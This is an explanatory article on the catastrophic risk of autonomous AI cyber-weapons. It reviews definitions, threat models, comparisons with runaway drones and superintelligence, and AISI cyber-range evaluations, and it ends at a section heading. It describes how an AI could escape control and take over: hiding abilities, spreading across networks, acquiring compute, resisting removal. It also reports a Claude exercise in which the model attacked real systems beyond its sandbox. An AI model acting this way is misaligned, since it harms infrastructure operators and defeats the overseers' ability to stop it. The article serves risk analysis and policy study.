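# Autonomous AI cyber-weapons and catastrophic risk: why losing control in cyberspace is different

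## What an autonomous cyber-weapon is

An autonomous cyber-weapon is an AI agent built to plan and carry out cyber attacks without human direction. For decades, governments and criminal groups have attacked computer networks with software that people write, aim and supervise. An autonomous cyber-weapon is given a goal, then finds its own way into the target network, changes its approach when something fails and chooses when to strike. Some researchers argue that such an agent could escape its operators' control and cause losses on the scale of a major natural disaster, and that this could happen long before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

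### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or action that takes advantage of the flaw. Malware is harmful software, and a worm is malware that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. A botnet is a set of compromised computers under common control. Command and control is the channel an attacker uses to send orders to machines inside a victim's network and get data back.

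Suppose a criminal group decides to extort a regional water company. The group reads the company's website and job advertisements to learn which remote-access product its engineers use. The product has a vulnerability that its maker fixed in the spring, but the water company never installed the update. The group buys an exploit and uses it to gain a foothold on one office computer, where it installs malware that will survive a restart. It sends the malware commands through a botnet, a network of other people's hijacked machines, to hide where the commands come from. Over three weeks, the group works its way from the office network to the industrial control system, the computers that run the pumps and valves. Then it locks the billing records, threatens to disrupt the pumps and demands payment.

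Most intrusions follow roughly this order, which the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin turned into a seven-step model, the Cyber Kill Chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the exploit), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, examine which of these steps AI tools can already perform and find them weakest at the last. In the invented case, this is the step where the group decides that billing records plus a threat to the pumps will get it paid, a decision it can't get from an exploit.

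### What the AI part consists of

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that can perform complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent is built around a model, which consists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine what output the model produces from a given input. A large model has billions of them. Running the model to produce output is called inference. Developers add ordinary software around the model that lets it use tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back in.

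A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. An agent that uses a large model needs far more storage and computing power than a worm. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread worldwide in 2017, took up only a few hundred kilobytes each and ran on ordinary office computers. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed requires specialised chips. An agent can still act through a small machine while its model runs on a large one elsewhere, so the computer that launches an attack need not be the one that holds the model.

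### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers very different things in this field. A worm already runs without a human operator. WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $14 billion in damage by the figure Dubber and Lazar cite, had no adaptive logic. Each followed fixed rules and tried the same few ways into every machine it reached. If defenders closed those ways in, the worm could not devise new ones.

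A language model that assists a human operator is flexible but does not act independently, since a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. According to Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, hacking units from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now rely on such models to sort through stolen mailboxes, translate documents and outline the structure of networks.

An AI agent does more of the work when it carries out steps that people have chosen, while its operators name the target and make the important decisions. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

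An agent that plans and runs the whole campaign has to be given only the goal. Dubber and Lazar sketch one as a group of specialised programs for tasks such as collecting information, handling network traffic and writing code. An "operations module", a planning model, assigns the work and revises the plan as results come in. In their example, a state sponsor instructs the system only to disrupt another country's elections. The operations module selects the systems to attack. It schedules the attack for eight days before the vote because stolen documents show that the electoral commission prints its paper rolls a week ahead.

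Only an agent that runs the whole campaign is an autonomous cyber-weapon, but the boundary is not always clear. When an agent's moves come too fast for anyone to study, an operator who approves each one at a glance is only nominally directing the agent.

### Two working definitions

Dubber and Lazar call the military version of an autonomous cyber-weapon a military AI cyber agent (MAICA), which is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. Military use matters to their argument because they expect armed forces to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies.

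In March 2026 policy researchers proposed a second term, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. The owner can be anyone, including a criminal gang, a government contractor or a firm that tests its clients' security. To qualify, an agent must be able to run an entire attack on a well-defended network, over weeks or longer, without supervision. It must also be able to keep itself running by setting up its own infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

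The two terms overlap but are not equivalent. A crude army agent that runs unaided for an afternoon is a MAICA but far from being a HACCA, while a ransomware gang's agent might be a HACCA but could not be a MAICA. Claims that such weapons exist, or are five years off, therefore depend on the definition used, since an agent can be a MAICA without being able to pay for its own servers.

The HACCA definition takes its standard of competence from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024 to help AI companies judge which attackers they could stop from stealing their model weights. The scale sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full, and the table condenses them.

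| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who runs operations like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
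| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The levels classify operations, not the organisations that run them. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for very few operations. The budgets also exclude what an attacker has already built. A state with decades of infrastructure pays far less for an additional operation than a newcomer would for the same result, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the cost of breaking into it.

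A HACCA must reach at least OC3, the equivalent of ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. The threshold is set there because OC3 is roughly where attackers move from opportunistic attacks to campaigns that can last months and seriously damage a well-defended target. Criminals of about this calibre carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. Operations at this level also start to interest governments, which can use them for high-priority espionage, attacks on national infrastructure, or access to systems held in reserve for a future war.

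OC3 is an awkward standard for judging software. The category includes disgruntled employees, who have little money but a lot of access, while the HACCA threshold refers only to outside groups. Headcount is also a poor measure. Skilled people are scarce in a criminal operation, but anyone with an agent that can do one hacker's job can run ten copies for the price of the computing. If the agent is mediocre, though, all ten copies may get stuck at the same point.

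### Catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar take their idea of catastrophe from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. Posner defines a catastrophic risk as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, a large part of which often can't be priced in money. He placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale, below pandemics, global warming and large asteroid strikes.

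This is a high standard. WannaCry and NotPetya were very expensive, but neither comes close to the tsunami. The standard still falls far short of human extinction, though much public argument about AI treats the two as the same. An attack that cut off power and water to a large region for weeks might reach the lower end of Posner's scale without threatening human survival. The cyber-weapon argument therefore doesn't depend on extinction being plausible, and it provides little evidence about whether extinction is likely.

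### Loss of control

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 definition ended with "no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 glossary still uses that wording. The difference matters for cyber agents. Suppose copies of an agent were scattered across a country's networks, and engineers could remove them only by shutting down and rebuilding a large share of those networks. The 2026 definition plainly covers this case because regaining control would be extremely costly, but the older one arguably does not, because there is a clear path to regaining it.

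Other definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not mention how hard recovery would be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions across AI governance and other safety-critical industries and finds no consensus in either. Some definitions, read literally, include trivial events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control.

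Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, grades loss of control by severity. It distinguishes deviation (harm below the level of a national emergency), bounded loss of control (grave damage that people could still contain with great effort) and strict loss of control (the worst damage, with no possibility of recovery). An agent that had spread across a country's networks would fall into the bounded category as long as the networks could still be rebuilt.

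Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider severe loss of control implausible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. The disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Some of these questions are less uncertain for a cyber-weapon, since its builders would deliberately give it the ability to evade detection and then send it into networks they do not own. Whether it would use that ability against its own operators is just as uncertain as for other systems.

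### A tool or an actor

Autonomy and loss of control are separate properties. An agent that conducts a three-month campaign unaided is still a tool if somebody can redirect, change or stop it. If its victims can establish who is responsible for the attack, which is called attribution, they can threaten, prosecute or negotiate with that adversary. A rogue agent is one that keeps operating after its operators can no longer direct, change or stop it. Attribution might still lead investigators to the people who built it, but those people could not stop it.

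Catastrophe and loss of control can occur separately. A government could black out a rival's cities with an agent that followed every order, while a rogue agent could sit on forgotten servers for years and do little harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says of AI in general that an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also treats some unrecoverable cases as less than catastrophic. The claim about autonomous cyber-weapons requires both an agent that nobody can recall and losses of the size Posner had in mind.

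Some cases fall between tool and actor. If a hostile state hijacks an agent, the original operators no longer control it but someone else does, so the event is closer to the theft of a weapon than to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. An agent might also be under nobody's control because its maker intended that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI.

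## The argument that cyberspace is different

Public discussion of AI catastrophe has mostly been about two things, armed robots and superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar argue that a runaway cyber-weapon could do more damage than the robots and will be possible long before the superintelligence. In their view much of the danger comes from the nature of computer networks, so the agent itself would not have to be brilliant. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

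1. An AI agent can carry out a whole cyber operation without being superintelligent.
2. States have reason to build such agents and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies.
3. Software can copy itself and keep attacking without fuel, ammunition or maintenance.
4. Once copies of an agent have dispersed across the world's networks, nobody can reliably remove them all.
5. An agent that has escaped its operators can therefore cause losses on a catastrophic scale.

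Dubber and Lazar state the first premise with varying confidence. In one passage they write that current models already have the functions needed for autonomous operations at scale. In another they concede that a reliable planning module, the part that would run the campaign, is still "a technical possibility". Their evidence, from 2025, supports only the weaker claim.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that Dubber and Lazar leave mostly implicit. The first is that operators lose control. They mention a deployment that goes wrong and an agent that breaks out of the laboratory, and they expect rival states to field agents before testing them properly, but they do not explain in detail how the failure or the escape would happen. The second is that attacks on infrastructure can cause losses on Posner's scale. Their worked example ends with an electoral commission's servers wiped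 eight days before a vote, which is far less destructive than the 2004 tsunami.

### Which premises matter most

The argument depends on the first premise, because an attack that needs people at every step ends when the people stop. The second premise's claim about who builds the agent, a state or a criminal gang, hardly matters to the conclusion, though a state's involvement makes a capable agent more likely. Its claim about the target matters a great deal. The Conficker worm, which began to spread in 2008, had at one point infected an estimated 8 to 15 million computers. Its makers released as many as five variants to stay ahead of the security industry, which needed a major joint effort to contain it. Conficker is not considered a great catastrophe, because its makers did little with the computers they controlled.

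The fourth premise is stronger than the argument needs. An agent that defenders could remove in three months would still have had three months to attack power stations. But if engineers can restore power by hand within a day, even an agent that nobody can ever remove might cause only a long series of expensive nuisances. The risk depends on how quickly the agent can do damage compared with how quickly people can repair the damage and shut the agent out. The third premise matters mainly because it supports the fourth, since an agent that soon ran out of supplies would not need to be removed.

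Dubber and Lazar criticise other researchers for compounding conditional probabilities, but their own argument has the same structure. If each of the four premises and the two implicit ones has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 12 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since an agent able to break into a power company would also tend to be good at hiding, and that raises the figure. Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), whose report *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* introduced the term HACCA, class sustained loss of control over such agents as a tail risk, an unlikely event with very large consequences. Posner's definition of catastrophic risk allows for a low probability.

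### Runaway physical weapons

Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue armed robot to an industrial accident. The robot can do only limited harm before it runs out of fuel or ammunition or breaks down.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) offers a more exact way to make the comparison. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between failing and being corrected. That harm depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

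He applies this to weapons that attack enemy radars, and supposes that they all have a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen, so the fault has little time to cause harm. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds, but it destroys itself in the attack, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A fully autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when he wrote, might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

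A cyber agent differs from the drone mainly in ammunition and reach. It can keep attacking one network after another for as long as it has a computer to run on, and distance hardly slows it down. Correcting it might also take far longer, because its operators may not know where its copies are.

The industrial-accident comparison is less convincing for a fleet. Identical weapons run identical software, so they share any flaw. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of drones could. He thinks the result could be catastrophic, with heavy civilian casualties or an unintended escalation in a crisis. Dubber and Lazar compare one robot with a whole network of software copies, which exaggerates the difference. It would be fairer to compare ten thousand drones with ten thousand copies of an agent. The agent still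 looks worse in that comparison because it can make more copies of itself, while the drones cannot.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions, and judge that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it in the near term. The obstacle is manufacturing more than cost. They cite an estimate that small anti-personnel drones at $100 each could kill 100,000 people for about $40 million, allowing for failures and delivery. But they also cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Production in the Ukraine war has since exceeded that forecast, and both sides now build drones by the million, although people still steer most of them. The million-death threshold is also more than four times the death toll of Posner's tsunami. By the standard that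 Dubber and Lazar use, a large enough swarm might qualify as a catastrophe, although these estimates concern deliberate attacks and not weapons that have run out of control.

In the abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Dubber and Lazar write that their agents "resist containment in ways no physical system can". This overlooks disease. A virus is a physical system that copies itself and crosses borders without help, and Posner ranks pandemics well above the tsunami. In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre compares malware to a pathogen. Both spread from host to host, which drones cannot do. But unlike pathogens, which mutate, the malware of the time changed only when people rewrote it. He argues that Conficker's basic weakness was that its updates came at human speed.

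An agent that could rewrite its own tools would not have this weakness. Scharre asked David Brumley about this possibility. Brumley's team built the program that won an American government contest for automated hacking in 2016. He agreed that such malware might get out of control, and thought "it would be a really big pain for a while", a much milder forecast than Dubber and Lazar's.

### What an agent needs to keep running

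A cyber agent needs continuous access to processors, electricity, storage and a network connection, so the claim that it needs no logistics is literally false. The argument depends on how scarce those resources are.

A hijacked machine comes with electricity and a network connection, both at its owner's expense. Storage is cheap, and Dubber and Lazar list several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. Processors are harder to obtain, because the specialised chips that a large model needs are mostly in data centres, where somebody pays for them and has reason to notice unexplained use. Large models also take longer to copy. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 500-gigabyte file takes more than an hour to transfer, while one the size of NotPetya takes a few thousandths of a second.

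Dubber and Lazar accept much of this when they answer the objection that such an agent would be too large to hide. They suggest it could install full copies only on suitable hardware, such as idle clusters of graphics processors or neglected cryptocurrency farms, and leave tiny loader programs everywhere else. It could also split one model across many machines, though they acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth would make it slower and easier to detect. They call these engineering hurdles and expect a well-funded state to overcome them within a few years. But their reply weakens their argument that defenders could never be certain of having cleared an internet with billions of vulnerable devices, because only a small fraction of those devices could run the model, and the loaders would be useless without it.

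An agent that cannot steal enough processors might rent them, but it would then need an income. Researchers who take the threat seriously treat getting computing power and money as a problem the agent would have to solve. Alongside its HACCA report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a separate analysis of how malicious agents could obtain both. METR, which tests AI systems, has modelled how a population of rogue agents might support itself.

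An exploit stops working on a machine once the owner fixes the underlying flaw, so a cyber agent with a fixed stock of exploits would gradually run out of ways in, somewhat as a weapon runs out of ammunition. To keep going, it would have to find new flaws, steal passwords or trick people into letting it in.

The contrast with physical weapons still holds, but in a weaker form. An agent built to break into servers can use the same skills to take over one with the processors it needs, whereas a runaway drone can't break into a depot and reload itself. How much this helps the agent depends on the size of the smallest model that can run a serious campaign. If that model fits on an ordinary gaming computer, it could run on millions of machines. If it needs a rack of specialised chips, defenders have far fewer places to search.

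### The superintelligence account

The case that a superintelligence would be dangerous comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both start from the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including harmful ones.

In an example that Bostrom made famous, a very capable AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to acquire money, factories and computers, which help it make paperclips, and to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. People are in the AI's way, even though it doesn't hate them. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system could cause human extinction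 unless its designers control its goals, and the way it modifies itself, with great precision.

Scharre traces the usual explanation of how a machine could become so much more capable than its makers to I. J. Good. In 1964, Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would design machines that were even better designers, and machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. Estimates of how long this would take range from minutes to decades. Bostrom argues that people must work out how to control such a machine before it exists, because afterwards it could outwit any attempt to contain it.

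| | Runaway physical weapon | Runaway cyber agent | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability required | Finding and striking one type of target | Planning and running a whole cyber operation unaided | Outperforming people at almost everything, including persuasion and research |
| Supplies needed | Fuel, ammunition, spare parts | Processors, electricity, storage, network access, ways into new systems | Processors and electricity at first, then whatever it can build or persuade people to provide |
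| Reach | The range of the weapon, or of every weapon with the same fault | Any network it can find a way into | The whole world, including things no network touches |
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Seconds for one action, an hour or more to copy a large model | Disputed: minutes to decades to outgrow human control |
| What must go wrong | It picks wrong targets and nobody corrects it in time | Operators can no longer stop it and it keeps attacking | Its goals conflict with human welfare and nobody corrects them in time |
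| How it ends | It runs out of fuel or ammunition, or somebody destroys it | Defenders clear out the copies or cut off their processors | Possibly never, since it would resist correction |
| Evidence available today | Autonomous weapons in service; accidents in other complex machines | Runaway worms; AI agents that attacked real systems during tests; no public case of one that nobody could remove | Theoretical arguments; experiments on much weaker systems |

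Dubber and Lazar complain that accounts of this kind show that a catastrophe is conceivable without specifying how an AI with bad goals would cause large-scale damage. They fear that governments will conclude they can wait for clearer signs.

The complaint is unfair to Bostrom, whose book describes a takeover in stages. The AI improves itself until it surpasses its programmers, then hides its abilities while it plans. It escapes its isolated computer by persuading its keepers or hacking, and spreads over the internet to gain hardware and knowledge. Finally it strikes, perhaps with self-replicating weapons it developed in secret. Yudkowsky had described another route in 2008, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to mix the products.

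Chin (2025) treats the problem more systematically in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which cites an earlier model of the main pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe. Chin repeats the complaint that most accounts are vague, and tries to remedy this by mapping the steps from an initial hazard to eventual harm for six kinds of catastrophic risk. The six include cyber attack and sudden loss of control as separate risks. An escaped cyber-weapon belongs under both, because it begins as a deliberate attack and has consequences nobody intended.

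A better objection to the superintelligence routes is that nobody can yet test them. The last stage of Bostrom's scenario requires a weapon that no one knows how to build. By contrast, researchers can already test whether an agent breaks into a simulated company or copies itself to a second machine, which makes the cyber scenario easier to investigate, though not necessarily more likely. But Dubber and Lazar's argument has a gap in nearly the same place as the one they criticise. They explain in detail how an agent would get into a network, and say very little about how the damage would grow from one wiped server to a catastrophe.

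### Losing control of an agent that has no goals of its own

In the superintelligence account, people lose control because the system pursues something they don't want. Scharre's 2016 definition is broader and includes any failure in which a system stops behaving as its operator intended, whatever the cause. To keep effective control, an operator must be able to predict what the system will do and correct the system when the prediction is wrong.

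A cyber agent could fail this test while following its orders. Suppose an army tells its agent to disable a rival's power grid and to survive removal by copying itself. The rival's defenders cut the channel that carries the army's commands. A week later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but the order to stop cannot reach the surviving copies, so they keep attacking.

The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, evidently worried about losing control of it, so they built in three limits. Stuxnet did nothing on computers without the equipment it targeted, each copy could spread by USB stick to only three more machines, and every copy was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012. It still infected more than 100,000 computers. In an AI agent that plans its own actions, some limits would be instructions that the agent has to interpret correctly.

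An incident disclosed in 2026 shows how an agent can misread its situation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, describes how Anthropic gave its model Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle with a hidden target. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on what it could enter. But Claude could reach real systems, and it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's mistake may not fully explain the incident, since the institute says Claude carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. An article in Just Security, by a colleague of the HACCA report's authors, treats the hacking incidents of 2026 as real-world evidence for two of that report's three routes to loss of control, misalignment and failures among interacting agents. The third route is exploitation by an adversary.

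People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. If an agent falsifies the pressure readings at a waterworks, the engineers can no longer run it safely, even if the agent has no plan to run it itself. An agent far less capable than a superintelligence could cause this.

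As agents improve, the cyber scenario and the superintelligence scenario become harder to tell apart. Dubber and Lazar already use a small-scale version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument when they suggest that an agent might work out for itself that replicating would help it achieve the goal its builders set.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities an AI system could use to undermine human control, including acting and planning autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, conducting cyber attacks, and doing AI research. Anyone building an agent for long cyber campaigns would want it to have most of these capabilities. The document distinguishes them from propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses them, and an agent could have every capability on the list and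 still obey its operators.

Skill at AI research would connect the two scenarios most directly. An agent that could improve its own model while running on stolen processors would be on the path that Good described. Dubber and Lazar expect cyber-weapons to arrive long before superintelligence. But hacking and AI research both consist largely of long programming tasks, so progress in one may bring progress in the other, and the interval between the two dangers could be shorter than they assume.

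## Whether an AI agent can run a whole cyber operation

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought that AI tools could handle most parts of an attack separately, but that nobody had yet combined them into an agent that could run a whole attack. Since then, general-purpose models have taken control of simulated company networks without help, though no human defenders worked against them and the testers chose the goal.

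### The seven stages

Dubber and Lazar looked for an AI tool at each stage of the Cyber Kill Chain. In reconnaissance, language models could already work quickly through material about a target that once took analysts days. For weaponisation, researchers had trained models to write exploit code, and OpenAI had reported state-backed groups using ChatGPT to develop malware. Delivery gets the exploit to the target, often through a deceptive email, and models could write emails that pass modern spam filters.

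In the exploitation stage, the exploit runs and gives the attacker a way in. Google saw Chinese and Iranian groups ask its Gemini model for help with this stage and use the answers in live intrusions. In installation, the attacker plants malware that keeps the way in open, and developers demonstrated malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code so that security software won't recognise it. For command and control, researchers built a prototype that picked up its orders from social media posts.

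Dubber and Lazar concluded that specialised tools could complete the first six of an attack's seven stages "independently, or near independently", and that the remaining challenge was to integrate them. The weak point was the last stage, actions on objectives, where the attacker decides what to steal or break, and when. The most promising planner they found was COA-GPT, which drafts military plans within minutes and which its developers tested in a version of the video game StarCraft II.

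Some of this evidence shows less than Dubber and Lazar claim. When a hacker asks Gemini a question and then applies the answer, a person is still doing the work. Integrating the stages of an operation is also harder than it sounds, because a mistake in reconnaissance can spoil everything that follows. Dubber and Lazar expected engineers to solve this by having an operations module direct several specialised programs, but in the strongest results since then, a single general-purpose model did both the planning and the hacking.

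### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of advanced AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which mostly examine one skill at a time. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

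A real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether AI models can carry out such an attack, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network on which attacks can be tried safely. The range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit.

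By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said GPT-5.5's success suggested that the gains were not limited to one company's models.

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six may be partly luck, because a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress, since every attempt contributes to it. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office network and never reached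 the industrial part.

"The Last Ones" is an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The range's lack of defenders matters most, because in a real intrusion every clumsy move gives a security team a chance to notice the attacker and shut it out. On the range, an agent can make mistakes for hours and keep trying, so success there shows it can find a way through, but not that it can do so without being detected.

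Attempts are cheap. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. By then GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole attack, so the range was no longer much use for comparing the strongest models.

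### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the range's security. The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, protected internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on its machines. AISI did not plant a route through it. The agent's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

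Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the same year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, which would still be better than the newer Mythos Preview's six successes in ten on "The Last Ones". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

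GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished "The Last Ones" but came nowhere near finishing this range, so skill at following a planted route does not reliably predict whether a model can find its own. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs and mobile systems, which GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

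A misconfigured router made "Zero Energy" easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into external machines. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI said they began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Their successes therefore don't show that either model could have got in from the internet.

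AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and one of the Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users, nobody watching for intruders, and none of the cloud services that most companies depend on. Other features of the test may have lowered the models' performance. The network lacked the neglected old systems that real networks are often full of, and a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved the results.

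Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and give no evidence that it could evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' technical skill, but they might do worse against a company whose staff were fighting back.

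In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not reliably complete long attacks. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which was broadly consistent with that judgement. The December results are not consistent with it, at least for a simulated network without human defenders. The judgement may still be right for defended networks in the real world.

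Before AISI published these results, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework rates a model High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. The next level, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step guidance, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them. Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra, unveiled in September 2026, was the first model to reach Critical. AISI's researchers say the "Zero Energy" results support that rating for both Astra models.

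The rating concerns what a model can do, but ordinary customers get a more restricted version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would have to defeat those safeguards repeatedly over a long operation, whereas a government that built or stole a comparable model could run it without them.

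### From controlling a network to doing damage

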